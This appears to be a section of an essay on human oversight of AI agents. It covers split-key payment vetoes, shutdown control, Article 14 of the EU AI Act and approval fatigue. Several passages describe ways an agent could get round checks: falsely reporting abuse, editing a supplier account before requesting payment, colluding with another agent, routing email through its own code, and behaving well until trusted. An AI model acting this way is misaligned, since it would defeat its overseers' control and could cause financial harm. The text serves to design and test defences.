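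Their simplest example is a program that starts only after several users enter their passwords. They also mention secure multiparty computation, the kind of technique that Trilithium uses to split ML-DSA signatures. Because attackers might break into the computers, they suggest each party could also keep a physically separate part of the system.

This would cover far more than a payment key does, because an AI system that isn't running can't send messages or use its existing accounts. But each approval would cover everything the system does until the parties could next stop it, and they would gain nothing if someone had another working copy. Critch and Krueger added that the parties must not stop the system so often that it becomes useless.

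Critch and Krueger warned that control of a shutdown mechanism can be abused. If society depended on a powerful AI system, someone who could shut it down could threaten to do so. They recommended giving such control only to very secure and trustworthy institutions, and making that control revocable. They also saw the danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

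Taking control away from an abusive holder is sensible, but an agent could then bypass the veto by falsely reporting abuse, just as it could by falsely reporting a lost phone. Someone should investigate the report before anyone replaces the manager's share.

### Large effects from small actions

An agent can also cause harm through several steps that each look harmless. Suppose the company lets its agent correct spelling mistakes in supplier records. The agent uses that access to change a supplier's account number, waits a week and requests a payment to the new account. The phone compares the payment with the altered record, finds that they match and shows no warning. The manager reviews the payment but never sees the earlier change.

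Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations can be recognized only from a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and emailing an outsider may each be fine, but doing both in that order may leak data. Two agents can also break a rule together. In their example, one agent at a financial firm reads confidential information about a deal and then asks an agent on the trading side for help, although the firm must keep the two sides separate.

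One proposal is a program outside the agents that records what each agent has done and checks every new step against that history. For each rule, the program estimates the probability that the next step would break it. If that probability is 10% for each of three rules, and the risks are independent, the probability of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9, or about 27%. That might be enough to pause the agent and ask a person, even if 10% would not be.

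For the supplier payment, such a program could notify the phone that the agent had edited the account number a week earlier. But Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a program. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores are still rough measures of severity rather than tested probabilities. They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules. An agent that can write and run code might send email through its own program, and the checker would not detect that step.

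The company can also remove the agent's permission to edit account numbers. Then nobody has to notice the connection between an edit and the payment that follows.

### Reviewing 1,000 requests a day

Requiring phone approval for every small action would take too much time. At one minute each, 1,000 requests a day would take 16.7 hours, more than two people's full working days without a break. A minute is also short for reviewing a payment to a new account, because the manager should compare it with an invoice and a purchase order. At five minutes each, the same requests would take more than 83 hours. Even if the company hired enough people, approval fatigue would make the later reviews worse.

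Researchers, AI developers and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 reached a similar conclusion. People can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so the group recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. At other times, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

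The UT Austin lecture gives a similar scheme in more detail. An agent can read files and make easily undone local changes without asking. It should notify people about reversible changes that affect others. A person should approve the exact content of emails, published grades and software releases. Destructive actions, such as deleting data, need two people or a special emergency procedure.

Suppose 980 of the agent's 1,000 daily requests only read invoices or prepare drafts, and the other 20 are payments. The manager can spend five minutes on each payment and finish in 100 minutes. The company would still have to limit what the agent can read, because a leaked document can't be taken back.

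The Singapore group also suggests relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if the main concern is accidental errors. It is riskier if the agent might behave well only until it has more freedom, so a year of correct small payments is a poor reason to stop reviewing irreversible ones. The group's advice on agents doesn't cover agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals.

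### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some companies may also have a legal duty to let people oversee an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU's main rule on this. The rule requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

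This rule doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed it through an amending regulation signed on July 8, 2026 (available on EUR-Lex). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. Machinery now comes under separate rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to them by August 2, 2028.

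The invoice agent would probably not be a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether the high-risk rules apply depends mainly on the intended use. Those rules cover areas such as education and the administration of justice, as well as safety components in certain products. An agent that screens job applicants would be more likely to fall under Article 14 than one that pays suppliers.

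If the rule did apply, a split key would provide only part of what the overseer needs:

| What Article 14 says the overseer must be able to do | What a split key provides |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it operates | Very little, because the manager sees only the requests |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Nothing, and a long run of good requests may make this harder |
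| Interpret the system's output correctly | Some help, if the phone displays the request clearly |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The manager can refuse a request, but can't reverse a completed action |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | The phone can block signatures, but the agent keeps running |

Article 14 requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the exact requirements may vary. Kaptein and colleagues regard a pause for human approval as a direct way to implement the article, but they warn that sending every action to a reviewer would defeat its purpose. Baum and Laux set a higher standard. They hold that an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and step in when necessary, and that having to click "approve" each time doesn't by itself make someone an overseer.

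The second view fits the text better, because four of the five abilities in the table involve more than refusing a request. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) also stresses that the law requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. It cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose a knee injury from MRI scans. Although the clinicians could disagree with the AI, 45.5% of the errors they made with its assistance were due to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

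A cryptographic veto alone would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14, though it could be a useful part of a system that does. The company would also need to train the manager and provide a way to watch the agent's other work and a separate stop control. Surapani and colleagues argue that a consent screen shown only at the start is not enough, because people must be able to withdraw permission while the agent is working. The veto lets the manager do this for signed actions by refusing the next request.

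Baum and Laux add that a person who approves each action becomes part of the process and may lose the distance needed to judge it. They suggest an independent overseer at another level. In the payment example, a compliance officer could review each month's approvals for patterns that the manager missed.

The people setting up these controls could also decide some limits in advance, such as a daily payment limit on the phone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this kind of oversight can be compatible with Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends choosing the level of oversight based on the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. It also discusses a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, that would turn the Act's general duties on logging, transparency and oversight into more detailed requirements.

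Nobody yet knows how strictly human oversight will be checked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A split key would do well on a checklist that asks whether a person can block a payment. In an experiment with planted bad payments, the result would depend mostly on the manager and the display.

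A provider could also build in a split key that its customers never switch on. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act puts detailed design duties on providers but doesn't clearly require the companies using the systems to implement complex oversight measures. Those companies do have to assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority.

One rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act closely resembles a threshold. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A split key could enforce this by requiring a share from each person before the system releases the result for use, but it couldn't prove that they judged the match separately. The law allows exceptions for police, migration and border control where the two-person check would be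 disproportionate.

### A hard veto and false assurance

A hard veto is most valuable for a few actions that the company can't undo, such as moving its main reserves or publishing software to every customer. These actions are rare enough to review carefully, and one mistake can cost more than paying reviewers for years. In the Replit incident, the agent ignored a written instruction. It couldn't have bypassed a missing share that way, because no wording in a prompt or plan can replace the missing part of a signature.

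But the same certainty can mislead people about the agent's other actions. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating a takeover button as proof that people have effective control. A company might let the agent edit supplier records or write to customers because "it can't do anything without the manager's phone", and the veto would then make the company less safe in those areas.

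Critch and Krueger warn that a safety method that works for current AI systems can create a false sense of security if it fails for more capable ones. More capable agents still can't use a split key without the missing share, unless they find a way to break the cryptography. But they could find more ways to act without the key, because they may be better at persuading an accountant, finding a forgotten password or earning money in an account of their own.

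The company can test whether the share covers every effect on the list by switching off the phone and asking a security team to cause each one. The team should have the same accounts and tools as the agent and work on test systems, so that a success does no harm. If the team can pay a test supplier through the online banking login, the share doesn't cover that route. The company should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or account.
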